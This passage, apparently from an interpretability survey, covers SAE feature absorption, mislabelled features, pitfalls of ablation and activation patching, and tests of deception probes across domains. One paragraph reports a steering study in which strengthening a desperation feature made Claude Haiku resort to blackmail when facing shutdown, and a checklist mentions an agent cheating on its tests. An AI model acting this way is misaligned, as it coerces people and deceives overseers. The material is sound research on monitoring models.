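One well-understood cause of low recall is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named in *A is for Absorption*. It arises when one concept implies another. For example, if a word is "short", it starts with S.

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a direction s and the word "short" along a direction w. Both have length 1 and are at right angles, and the activation on "short" is s + w. Absorption then works as follows:

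1. A dictionary with the entries s and w reconstructs the activation by setting both to strength 1. The sparsity penalty depends on the total strength, which is 2.
2. If the second entry is (s + w)/√2 instead, it reconstructs the activation alone, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower.
3. This works only if the first entry is zero on "short", since otherwise the reconstruction would contain s twice. Training therefore teaches the encoder to turn off the "starts with S" feature for this word.
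4. On "snake" or "table salt", the first entry still fires on the S-words as before. Its top examples all start with S, and the label looks right.

Chanin and colleagues first produced the effect with four artificial features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE's entry for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present.

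In one dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 looks like a "starts with S" feature and identifies such words fairly well. It does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe can read its first letter from the activation. Feature 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as feature 6510's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S". Ablating feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other feature did. Ablating it no longer had this effect once the part of it that lies along the probe's direction was removed.

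Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, and more often in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features. SAEs with few active features tended to have high precision and low recall, and those with many had the reverse. No SAE matched a linear probe at identifying first letters.

Their measure of absorption is conservative because it counts a case only if the main feature is completely off and a single other feature clearly takes its place. It also relies on ablation, which stops working after layer 17 of this model, once attention has moved the spelling information to another token. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a later version that avoids ablation by measuring how much the other features contribute along the probe's direction. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates the resulting score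 with an example. If the main feature misses three of ten S-words and other features cover all three, the absorption score is 30%.

A general feature can also replace specific ones in an SAE. *HiPACE* (2026) derives when this lowers the total loss. Suppose k related concepts, such as kinds of fruit, are active together, and each has a component of size α that the shared "fruit" direction does not capture. Using only the shared direction adds kα² to the reconstruction error but leaves k − 1 fewer features active, so it lowers the total loss when the penalty per active feature exceeds α²k/(k − 1). For three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. If the strongest examples of the fruit feature happen to be about apples, the label "apple" will be too narrow.

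To look for absorption, a researcher can train a probe on the concept and list the inputs where the probe detects the concept but the feature doesn't fire. Other features that fire on those inputs may have absorbed the concept, and adding them to the alarm may restore some of the recall. But if the concept is known in advance and labelled examples exist, the probe is probably the better alarm.

### Coffee and coffins

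In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) manually checked feature labels written by a language model. They started from Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, which reported interpretable features that researchers could use to steer the model. They had no access to Claude's internals, so they used Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers.

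The basic results replicated. A layer-18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly on sentences more closely related to coffee. Steering with it changed the drink the model named as its favourite from a margarita to coffee, and steering against it removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. Several more abstract features, including one for regret and mourning, also behaved in line with their labels.

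Other labels quickly proved wrong. A layer-29 feature labeled "references to coffee" fired on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labeled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also fired on the exposure of a photograph. One labeled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire on "coffee" alone but did fire on "cup of poison". A supposed climate-change feature was active on 97% of tokens.

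Some of these failures are more serious than others. The "coff" feature would be usable if it were relabeled "words containing coff", but no specific topic would be an accurate label for a feature that fires on nearly everything.

Labels also failed to distinguish features from one another. Layer 18 has five coffee features, and the researchers wrote ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for the one about café culture. The feature with the matching label responded more strongly than the other four for only two of the five groups of terms, compared with one expected by chance. This is a common problem. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that people had labelled in two models and found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. Some duplication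 is natural because the features came from many layers, but a researcher can't use a label that fits 101 features to decide which one to monitor.

The coffee study shows that such failures are easy to find, but not how common they are, because Ronge and colleagues chose their examples and tested each on a handful of sentences. The "coff" feature also comes from near the end of the network, where the model is about to output its next token and features for strings of letters are less surprising.

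Applying the results to Claude also requires assuming that different models learn similar features. Anthropic's largest dictionary had about 34 million features, roughly a thousand times as many as one of the Llama dictionaries. Larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely. Anthropic found one San Francisco feature in a dictionary of a million features and eleven in the one with 34 million. A dictionary of that size could well have separate features for coffee and coffins, which would improve precision.

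Recall would probably be worse in a larger dictionary. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. It fell with size in all seven SAE designs they compared, including one built for larger dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues also saw more absorption in wider dictionaries. Neither study went beyond a million features, so applying their results to a 34-million-feature dictionary is an extrapolation. Still, a developer with a large proprietary dictionary has more reason to worry about missed cases than about false positives such as coffins.

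### What a feature does downstream

Everything so far concerns the inputs that make a feature fire. A label can describe those inputs correctly but reveal little about the feature's effect on the output. When Huang and colleagues tested neuron labels, they found that changing a neuron had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept in its label.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) studied features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the output of a model's MLPs. They reported their preliminary results in Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates*. Two of the features fire on the word "green", have similar top examples and directly promote green-related output tokens. When the researchers asked the model what colour grass is, suppressing one of these features changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

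The two features' connections to later features explain the difference. The researchers ranked these connections by weight, adjusted for how often the connected features are active together in real text. The feature that changed the answer feeds into features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other feature feeds into features for hex codes, the six-character codes for colours in web pages. When the researchers asked the model for the hex code of green and suppressed this second feature, the answer changed from the code for green to the code for blue.

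To test whether connections help in general, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt, while suppressing the others did not. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates by how likely each was to be the feature that changed the answer. It ranked each group several times, with the correct feature presented in each position equally often. The score is (rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1), so 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5.

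| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and promoted output tokens | 0.446 |
| Top examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With top examples alone, Opus did little better than guessing, partly because Goel and colleagues chose features whose top examples looked alike. Downstream features helped modestly. In a group of five, the correct feature's average rank would improve from about 2.8 to 2.4. The size of the gain is uncertain because the researchers tested only ten groups and reported no margin of error. They ask readers to treat the results like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

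They also applied the method to features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku normally recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. Several candidate features had similar top examples, but most fed into features for discussing desperation, and only one fed into features for experiencing it and acting on it. Of these candidates, only that one made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened.

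The label "desperation" is too coarse for an alarm on a coding agent. A feature that represents discussion of desperation would fire whenever the agent processed a distressed customer's email. It could have perfect precision and recall for that concept and still be no help in predicting what the agent will do.

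## Checking whether the model uses what was found

A network can represent a concept in its activations without using it. In each layer of GPT-2 Small, the MLP expands its input of 768 numbers into 3,072 hidden activations, then multiplies them by a matrix, W_out, to produce 768 outputs. Because there are fewer outputs than hidden activations, at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the result. These dimensions form the null space of W_out. Activations still vary along them from one input to the next, so a probe could detect a concept there with perfect accuracy even though that information never reaches later layers.

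Later layers can also receive a concept and use it for some other purpose, or not use it at all on the inputs under study. A probe can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to change the activation and see how the output changes.

### What each intervention can show

If v is a direction of length 1, the projection h·v is the reading of the concept in activation h. Ablation, patching and steering along v all replace this reading with some value c and leave the rest of the activation alone:

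h′ = h + (c − h·v)·v

Zero ablation sets the reading c to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average, and resampled ablation sets it to its value on another input picked at random. Patching sets c to its value on an input that differs from the current one in one chosen respect. Steering adds a fixed amount to c.

| Intervention | If the output changes as predicted | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The output depended on what the ablation removed, or the replacement value disturbed later layers | The model did not need the direction on these inputs, or other components made up for the loss |
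| Patching | The reading carries the difference between the two inputs, or the patch opened a route the model does not normally use | The difference travels elsewhere, or several components share it |
| Steering | Later layers respond to a push of this size | The push was too small, at the wrong layer, or along a direction that later layers ignore |

Of the three, ablation comes closest to testing whether the undisturbed model needs the direction. Steering is the weakest evidence for that claim because later layers may respond to a push that never occurs naturally. (A later section covers how reliable steering is.)

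The result of an ablation depends on the replacement value. Suppose a direction reads 11 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 9 when it is plural. A later layer subtracts 10 and chooses "is" if the result is positive and "are" if it is negative. For a singular subject, the options give:

| Replacement | Reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | +1 |
| Zero | 0 | −10 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 |
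| Random other input | 9 or 11 | −1 or +1 |

Zero ablation has by far the largest effect, but nearly all of it comes from removing the constant 10 that the later layer depends on. Zeroing a direction that read 10 on every input would also give −10, even though that direction would carry no information. Zero ablation is useful for checking whether a component can be deleted, but it is a poor test of whether the model uses the information.

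Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes the difference. However, no input in this example produces the mean reading of 10, and a more complex layer might react to it oddly. Resampling uses only readings that do occur, but half of the draws here match the original, so a single draw may have no effect and the researcher should look at many. Both methods also depend on which inputs are averaged or sampled. Wang and colleagues kept the grammar by averaging only over sentences of the same form, whereas an average over all English text would have removed it.

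### How a patch can create an effect

Patching seems safer, since the new reading comes from a real input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it can still mislead. Let A be the input that supplies the reading and B the one that receives it, with readings p_A and p_B. Then

patched = act_B + (p_A − p_B)·v

The patch can work only if the activation's component along v differs between the two inputs and later layers respond to changes along v. These two properties can come from unrelated sources.

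Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between inputs A and B but lies in the null space, so it has no effect on the output. Changing the second would change the output, but it is 0 on every natural input. Let act_A = (1, 0), act_B = (−1, 0) and v = (1, 1)/√2.

1. The readings are p_A = 1/√2 and p_B = −1/√2, so they differ by √2.
2. The patch adds √2·v, which is (1, 1), to act_B.
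3. The patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

Neither input produces (0, 1). The second coordinate has moved from 0 to 1, and the output changes as if the patch had transferred the concept. Patching the first coordinate alone gives (1, 0), which has the same effect on later layers as act_B. Patching the second alone changes nothing, because it is 0 on both inputs. Patching both coordinates copies all of act_A, which also leaves the output unchanged. The patch changes the output only when v mixes the two coordinates. If v lies at angle α to the first coordinate, the second becomes 2·cos α·sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees, where v contains equal parts of each.

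An automated search can pick such a direction, though nobody would pick it by hand. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching produces a desired output. The training objective depends only on the output, so it doesn't penalize a mixture.

Makelov and colleagues found a case in GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and the name mover heads in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov's team used DAS to find one direction for the position signal in this MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after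 layer 8. They then patched along each direction between prompts with the names in opposite orders, such as "Mary and John" and "John and Mary", using names, objects and sentence templates absent from the DAS training data.

In the results below, a 100% reduction would mean that the model no longer favours the right name over the repeated one, and a larger reduction would mean that it favours the repeated name on average.

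| What the researchers patched | Reduction in logit difference | Share of answers switched to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without the part name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

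The MLP direction closely matches the two-coordinate example. It is a nearly equal mixture of a null-space part, with a length of about 0.65, and a remainder, with a length of about 0.75. The null-space part cannot influence the output by itself, yet most of the effect disappears when it is removed. Patching the whole MLP even helps the model slightly. The residual-stream direction, by contrast, keeps most of its effect when its null-space part is removed. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention responds most strongly, compared with typically about 0.03 for two random directions.

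An alternative explanation is that the MLP contains two real position signals that normally cancel. Patching the whole layer would change both, so they would still cancel, while patching one direction would break the cancellation. This is mathematically possible, but the team considers it unlikely, partly because of an experiment in which they gave an MLP random weights and ran DAS on its hidden activations. They then added the change the patch caused in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. The resulting direction reduced the logit difference even more than the original had. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so the direction's effect must come from the layer's location, between heads that write the signal and heads that read it.

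The same reasoning suggests that such directions are common. An MLP's hidden activations preserve most of what can be read from its input, and W_out can write in almost any direction of the residual stream. An MLP therefore meets both conditions when it sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream without using it.

### Editing a fact where it is not stored

The illusion also affects claims about where a model stores facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained directions in MLPs so that patching along them from "The Colosseum is in" would make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The patches often worked, but the effect vanished when the team removed the null-space part of each direction, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing.

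ROME, an editing method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, makes such a change permanent. It adds a simple term to one MLP's output matrix:

W′_out = W_out + a·bᵀ

The edit adds (b·x)·a to the layer's output, where x is a hidden activation. The method chooses b so that b·x is large when the text mentions the Eiffel Tower and small otherwise, and chooses a so that later layers produce the answer "Rome". The layer need not have stored "Paris". The edit needs a layer where x identifies the subject and whose output can carry a to later layers, and many layers meet both conditions. The new association then outweighs the old one, wherever the old one is stored.

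This would explain an earlier result from Peter Hase and colleagues, who found that ROME edits succeed whether or not the edited layer seems to hold the fact. To test the explanation, Makelov and colleagues converted ROME edits into interventions along a single direction. The two matched closely in layers 20 to 35 of the model's 48. The team scored each change by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

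rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Raising the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.90 would give a score of 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. Without the null-space part of the direction, every score fell below 0.001.

A developer who only wants to change the model's answer can accept an edit that works by a new route. But the edit's success does not show that the fact was stored in the edited layer. The edit may also be shallow, since other researchers have found that edits often fail to carry over to related facts, such as which country the tower would now be in. The comparison with ROME did not test this.

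### The dispute over the word "illusion"

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), by the developers of DAS, accepts the algebra and agrees that such directions will be common in MLPs that lie between communicating components. It treats these directions as facts about the geometry of representations and objects to calling them illusions.

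Their main argument uses a toy network from the original paper. The network turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. The third value carries the signal, the first has no effect, and the second is always 0. Patching the third value from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives the hidden values (3, 2, 1) and also outputs 5, which is another example of the illusion.

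Wu and colleagues apply the null-space test to the direction that everyone accepts, (0, 0, 1). Removing its null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect, so the accepted direction would also count as an illusion.

The 20% depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45, whereas a patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 makes the loss smaller, not larger as Wu and colleagues say in a footnote. The patched values are then (1, 1.6, 1.8), the output is 5, and the accepted direction passes. The illusory direction also passes, because its remainder points the same way. Without rescaling, both directions fail, and the illusory one keeps more of its effect (40%) than the accepted one. The objection therefore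 holds in a modified form, which is that the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's coordinates makes the suspect direction the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2, the equivalent rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of other components. Calling the MLP direction illusory therefore assumes that attention heads and MLPs are the right units for an explanation. Most circuit research makes this assumption too, but a patching experiment cannot prove it.

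In the rest of their reply, Wu and colleagues reproduce the main contrast, with about 70% of answers switched in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They read the 4% as a failure to find anything, since their own DAS studies routinely reach far higher rates, such as 85% on a reasoning task. They also object that a fall in the logit difference can be trivial. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the model's behaviour stays the same.

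GPT-2 differs from that example because it starts from a logit difference of about 3.3. A 46.7% reduction lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. This is a substantial effect for one component in a circuit where several contribute, even if few answers change.

The objection to the fact patches is stronger because the original team trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. A direction trained this way may only insert the answer "Rome", and would probably fail on any other landmark. Wu and colleagues would train on many examples and test on different ones. The name experiment used separate test sentences and still produced the effect, so overfitting cannot be the whole explanation.

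The claim that still holds is narrower than the original paper's title suggests. If a search optimised a direction for patching, a successful patch along it does not show that the model normally uses that direction. The null-space test is a useful warning, but it can't settle whether the model uses the direction. The random-weight experiment is better evidence because it produces the effect in a layer that has learned nothing.

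### Activations outside the normal range

In the two-coordinate example, the network never reaches the state (0, 1) by itself. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often interventions produce such states. It compares natural activations with those from patching along a difference of means, from SAE reconstructions and from a variant of DAS. All three moved activations further from the natural distribution than natural samples lie from each other.

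Using readings from real inputs doesn't prevent this. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, which includes the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that some combination will leave the natural region unless the region is a box aligned with the coordinates. Resampled ablation can therefore produce an unnatural activation even though the reading it substitutes is natural.

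A patch that moves activations outside the region natural inputs occupy is harmless if later layers ignore the change, as they do in a null space, or if they respond only to the sign of a value and the patch changes only its size. It does harm when it activates part of the network that is silent on natural inputs. In the paper's example, a small network has three hidden units, and activity in any of them means "class A". The third unit stays at zero on all natural inputs. Adding the difference of means to one class B example switches the answer to A, but only the third unit is active, so the patch produces the expected answer through a unit that no natural class A input activates.

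A patch can also look harmless in one context and change behaviour in another. Grant and colleagues extend the same network with a context value, and the network should give a third answer, C, only when that value is above 1. After the patch, a value above 0.75 is enough to produce C. Tests that only use values below 0.75 would miss this change.

Adding a vector can change a model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. That is acceptable if a developer claims only that the vector changes the answer, but not if the claim is about how the model normally reaches it.

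Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether a researcher can tell which route an intervention took. Nobody knows the true route in an ordinary model, so they planted hidden routes in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit activates only when the input to a later MLP goes further in some direction than it does on any benchmark prompt, so the models' decisions on those prompts stayed the same. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after sentences about a king or a queen. If an intervention succeeded with the planted units on and failed with them off, it had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

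They scored detectors by the probability that a wrong-mechanism success ranks above a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover both tasks and all four models:

| Detector | Route visible in single neurons | Every neuron within its usual range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Restricting later neurons to their usual ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
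| The same, after moving activity to a nearby natural pattern | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations at the point of intervention is a poor indicator of whether an intervention worked through the model's own mechanism. On the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were usually closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the right one. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change is enough to alter the decision through a planted route, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

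The second detector records the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts with the same answer, reruns the intervention with every neuron held within its range, and measures how much of the decision disappears. This works when the hidden route pushes single neurons beyond their usual values. Its high scores on such routes are partly a result of the test's design, since Liu and Chen made three of their four kinds of route detectable in this way. The fourth kind, which no detector finds reliably, spreads the push over 128 neurons and keeps each within its usual range, so that only the combination is unusual.

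DAS often used the planted routes. When Liu and Chen trained it on pronouns in models with visible routes, those routes supplied most of the decision in 81–100% of its successes. On verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B. These rates depend on how strong the planted routes were made, so they are not estimates for ordinary models. But they show that DAS can have a high success rate while making almost no use of the natural mechanism.

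In unmodified models, the downstream test flagged at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the planted routes, the test flagged 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the visible kinds, but at most 2.6% for the kind that keeps neurons in range. The low rate in unmodified models is therefore good evidence against the visible kinds on these tasks, but almost no evidence about the kind that keeps neurons in range.

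They also ran DAS in unmodified models after excluding the main axis of variation and the direction DAS had first found. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS still succeeded on 24–33% of examples, and none of its 2,232 successes relied on out-of-range neurons. The genuine signal probably covers more directions than they had excluded, which supports Wu and colleagues' view that a second working direction need not be spurious. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the test flagged 49 of 154 such successes on verb agreement, though nobody has confirmed that these used a wrong mechanism.

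Researchers can try to prevent the problem during the search. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for distance between the patched activation and the average natural activation with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. They warn that hidden routes can remain even when the distance is reduced, and the poor scores for distance above support this warning. Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activity in later layers. For pronouns in GPT-2, this cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on visible planted routes from at least 98.5% to under 5%. It also lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they barred the search from the genuine directions, the penalty removed only some of the false successes. The success rate fell from 34.5–66% to 17–41%, depending on the kind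 of route, but at least 92% of the remaining successes relied mainly on the planted routes.

### When a component in use looks idle

Ablation can also understate a component's role, because later components may compensate for the loss of an earlier one. Researchers call this self-repair. For example, backup heads take over when researchers ablate GPT-2's name movers. Thomas McGrath and colleagues described the same behaviour in large language models in 2023, and Makelov and colleagues cite it as a reason patching a whole component can miss its role.

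The size of the error is easy to see in an example. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to a logit difference of 3.5. When a researcher ablates it, later heads contribute 1.5 more than usual, and the logit difference falls only to 3.0:

measured drop = direct contribution − compensation = 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5

The head seems to account for 14% of the result, although it supplied 57% of it in the normal run. The researcher can recover the full drop of 2.0 by repeating the ablation while holding all later components at their outputs from the normal run. This larger figure measures the head's contribution when the network runs normally, while the smaller one predicts the effect of removing the head. However, holding later components fixed creates a combination of activations that the network might never produce.

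A role can also look absent because several components share it. Wu and colleagues searched for the position signal in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Patching along a direction in the attention block's combined output switched about 48% of answers. The same search within any single head switched none. Heads 6 and 10 mattered most when the team left out one head at a time, but even those two together reached less than 20%. Testing heads individually would have suggested that none carried the signal. Part of this is due to the measure, which gives no credit for weakening an answer without changing it, so the size of the change in logits is worth reporting as well. (A later section covers the choice of measure for circuits.)

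Fully redundant components, such as the two nodes in an earlier example that each copied the same input, need to be ablated together. Testing every pair of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads would take 10,296 ablations, so researchers usually start with heads that write in similar directions or attend to the same tokens.

### An order for the checks

Below, the checks that need only a few runs of the model come first, and those that need further training or detailed tracing come later.

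1. Write down the claim. "Changing this direction changes the answer" needs a successful intervention and a test of side effects. "The model uses this direction to reach the answer" needs the remaining steps.
2. Ablate the direction on natural inputs with resampled readings, and compare the effect with that of random directions changed by the same amount. For the "desperate" direction, this would mean inserting readings from other coding jobs and counting how often the agent still cheats on its tests.
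3. If nothing happens, hold later components fixed and repeat the ablation, then ablate likely partners together. If there is still no effect, the evidence is against the claim for these inputs.
4. If the ablation has an effect, patch between matched inputs in both directions, using examples that played no part in finding the direction.
5. Patch the whole component that contains the direction, and patch along the direction without its null-space part. If the direction has a large effect and both of these have little, suspect a mixture like the one in GPT-2's MLP.
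6. Restrict later neurons to their usual ranges and see whether the effect remains. If it disappears, the intervention probably relied on an unnatural state. If it remains, a route that keeps every neuron in range is still possible.
7. If a search such as DAS produced the direction, repeat the search with random weights in that layer. An equally effective direction there means that the original result says little about what the layer learned.
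8. Find out which earlier components write to the direction and which later ones read from it.

The residual stream is a safer place to search than a single MLP. Everything earlier layers pass on at a token goes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch at that token. A direction from a difference of means carries less risk at steps 5 and 7, because nobody optimised it to change the output. It still needs step 6, since a difference-of-means patch activated a silent unit in Grant and colleagues' small network.

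## Testing a direction on new topics, styles and conversations

A direction can pass every earlier check on inputs that closely resemble its discovery set, the inputs researchers used to find it. Those results don't test the claim that the direction is general. Most alarms depend on this claim because nobody can choose in advance what a deployed model will read or write.

### Designing the test

Researchers often set aside a random tenth of their examples and test the direction on those. This reveals whether a probe has memorised its training examples, but not whether it has learned a quirk of the dataset, because the held-out examples have the same quirk.

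Papers usually report the results of such tests as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a deception probe, this is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe scores every honest example above every deceptive one.

A perfect AUROC on new topics may be weak evidence that a probe will work on new formats. *Rift* (2026) describes probes that were each trained on a small model's lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested on the other two. All six AUROCs were 1.000. But every example followed the same template, so a probe that recognised the template's deceptive version would also score 1.000. A stricter test would be to train a probe on one format of deception and test it on another, which *Rift*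 leaves to future work.

A good design starts with a list of everything the discovery set held constant. For the "desperate" direction in Claude, the list might look like this:

| Property | Discovery set | Change for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Events in a character's life | Failing software tests, missed deadlines |
| Wording | The model's own prose | The same events in slang, in formal English, with typing errors |
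| Format | Short stories | Emails, code comments, error logs |
| Length | One paragraph | Several thousand words |
| Persona | A narrator | The assistant in its usual role, or playing a character |
| Conversation turn | A single text | The fifth or fiftieth exchange |

Each test should change one row and keep the others fixed, because if several change at once and the direction fails, you can't tell which change caused the failure. A last test can change all the rows together, since they will also change together in real use.

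The test data should come from whole domains that played no part in training. With several datasets, a researcher can leave out each one in turn:

LODO_i = AUROC on dataset i of a probe trained on all the other datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies this leave-one-dataset-out procedure to classifiers of malicious prompts. *Latent Undertow* (2026) applies it to probes on Llama-3.1-8B with 29 datasets. The best type of probe had an average AUC of 0.918 on the datasets left out, compared with 0.998 when training and test examples came from the same datasets, which means the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 0.2% to 8.2%. The paper attributes the drop to the probes having learned a mixture of the intent behind a prompt and surface features of each dataset.

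The researcher should make every other choice before looking at the new domain. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of how models represent questions that lack necessary information, froze each probe and the scaling of its inputs before testing them on the new domain. In the robustness checks, the researchers chose the layer using only the training dataset and fixed a decision rule for each analysis before running it. They also removed the part of each activation that word frequencies could predict, to see whether the probes relied on vocabulary.

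A random network is an even more useful baseline on new inputs than on familiar ones. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) tested an image-processing network on scenes from two artificial worlds drawn in different styles. Within one world, probes reached an average correlation with the true values of 0.91 on the trained network and 0.51 on a random network. When probes for the animals' positions were trained on one world and tested on the other, their correlation was about 0.76 on the trained network and zero or below on the random one.

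Finally, the test needs cases in which either the concept or its likely confound is present without the other. If every deceptive answer in a dataset follows an instruction to deceive and every honest answer follows an ordinary prompt, a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. Adding honest answers that follow an instruction to deceive helps testers tell whether the probe detects deception or only the instruction.

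### Reading a matrix of training and test domains

A researcher with several domains can train a probe on each, test it on all of them, and set out the results in a matrix. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, did this with three deception datasets and Google's Gemma 3 models. One dataset has factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or falsely. Another has characters with a reason to deceive, and the third has answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, with 27 billion parameters:

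| Trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on characters | Tested on beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Characters | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The diagonal shows how well each probe does on the dataset it was trained on. A low value there would mean the probe had learned little that could transfer. Each row shows how well one probe generalises to the other datasets, and each column shows which training datasets produce probes that work on a given dataset. Here, only the probe trained on the beliefs dataset works on that dataset.

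Transfer can also work only one way. The characters probe does fairly well on the questions, while the questions probe is no better than chance on the characters. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could conclude either that the probes transfer or that they don't, depending on the test.

A value far below 0.5 differs from chance. At 0.15, the questions probe gives the honest answer the higher deception score in 85% of pairs, so its scores are related to the labels, but with the sign reversed. Averages can hide this, because 0.15 and 0.85 average to 0.5.

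Probes may transfer poorly because each one uses the layer that suited its own training data. When Kumar retrained the probes at the best layer for the test domain, the average transfer score was still only 0.574. The paper gives an average of 0.602 before retraining, but the six off-diagonal values in its matrix average 0.418, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

The AUROC also doesn't test the threshold an alarm needs. Suppose a probe gives honest examples scores of 1 and 2 in one domain and deceptive ones 3 and 4. In another domain, the honest examples get 6 and 7 and the deceptive ones 8 and 9. The AUROC is 1 in each domain, but pooling them lowers it to 0.75, because the deceptive example scores higher in only 12 of the 16 honest-deceptive pairs. A threshold of 2.5 would flag everything in the second domain, and one of 7.5 would miss every deception in the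 first. *Latent Undertow* reports a similar drop for one non-linear probe, whose AUROC averaged 0.844 within the held-out datasets but was only 0.747 when they were pooled.

### A factuality direction that reverses during a conversation

A single conversation can change a model's inputs enough to reverse a direction's reading. Lampinen, Li and colleagues showed this in Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They wrote yes/no questions with clear answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and presented each one once with "Yes" and once with "No" as the model's answer. They recorded the activation on the answer token and trained a linear probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. With no earlier conversation, the probe cleanly separated the answers to questions left out of its training.

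They then placed an "opposite day" prompt before the questions. The user asks for the opposite of every real answer, and two sample questions with wrong answers follow. The separation weakened after the instruction and reversed after the samples, so false answers scored as more factual than true ones. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

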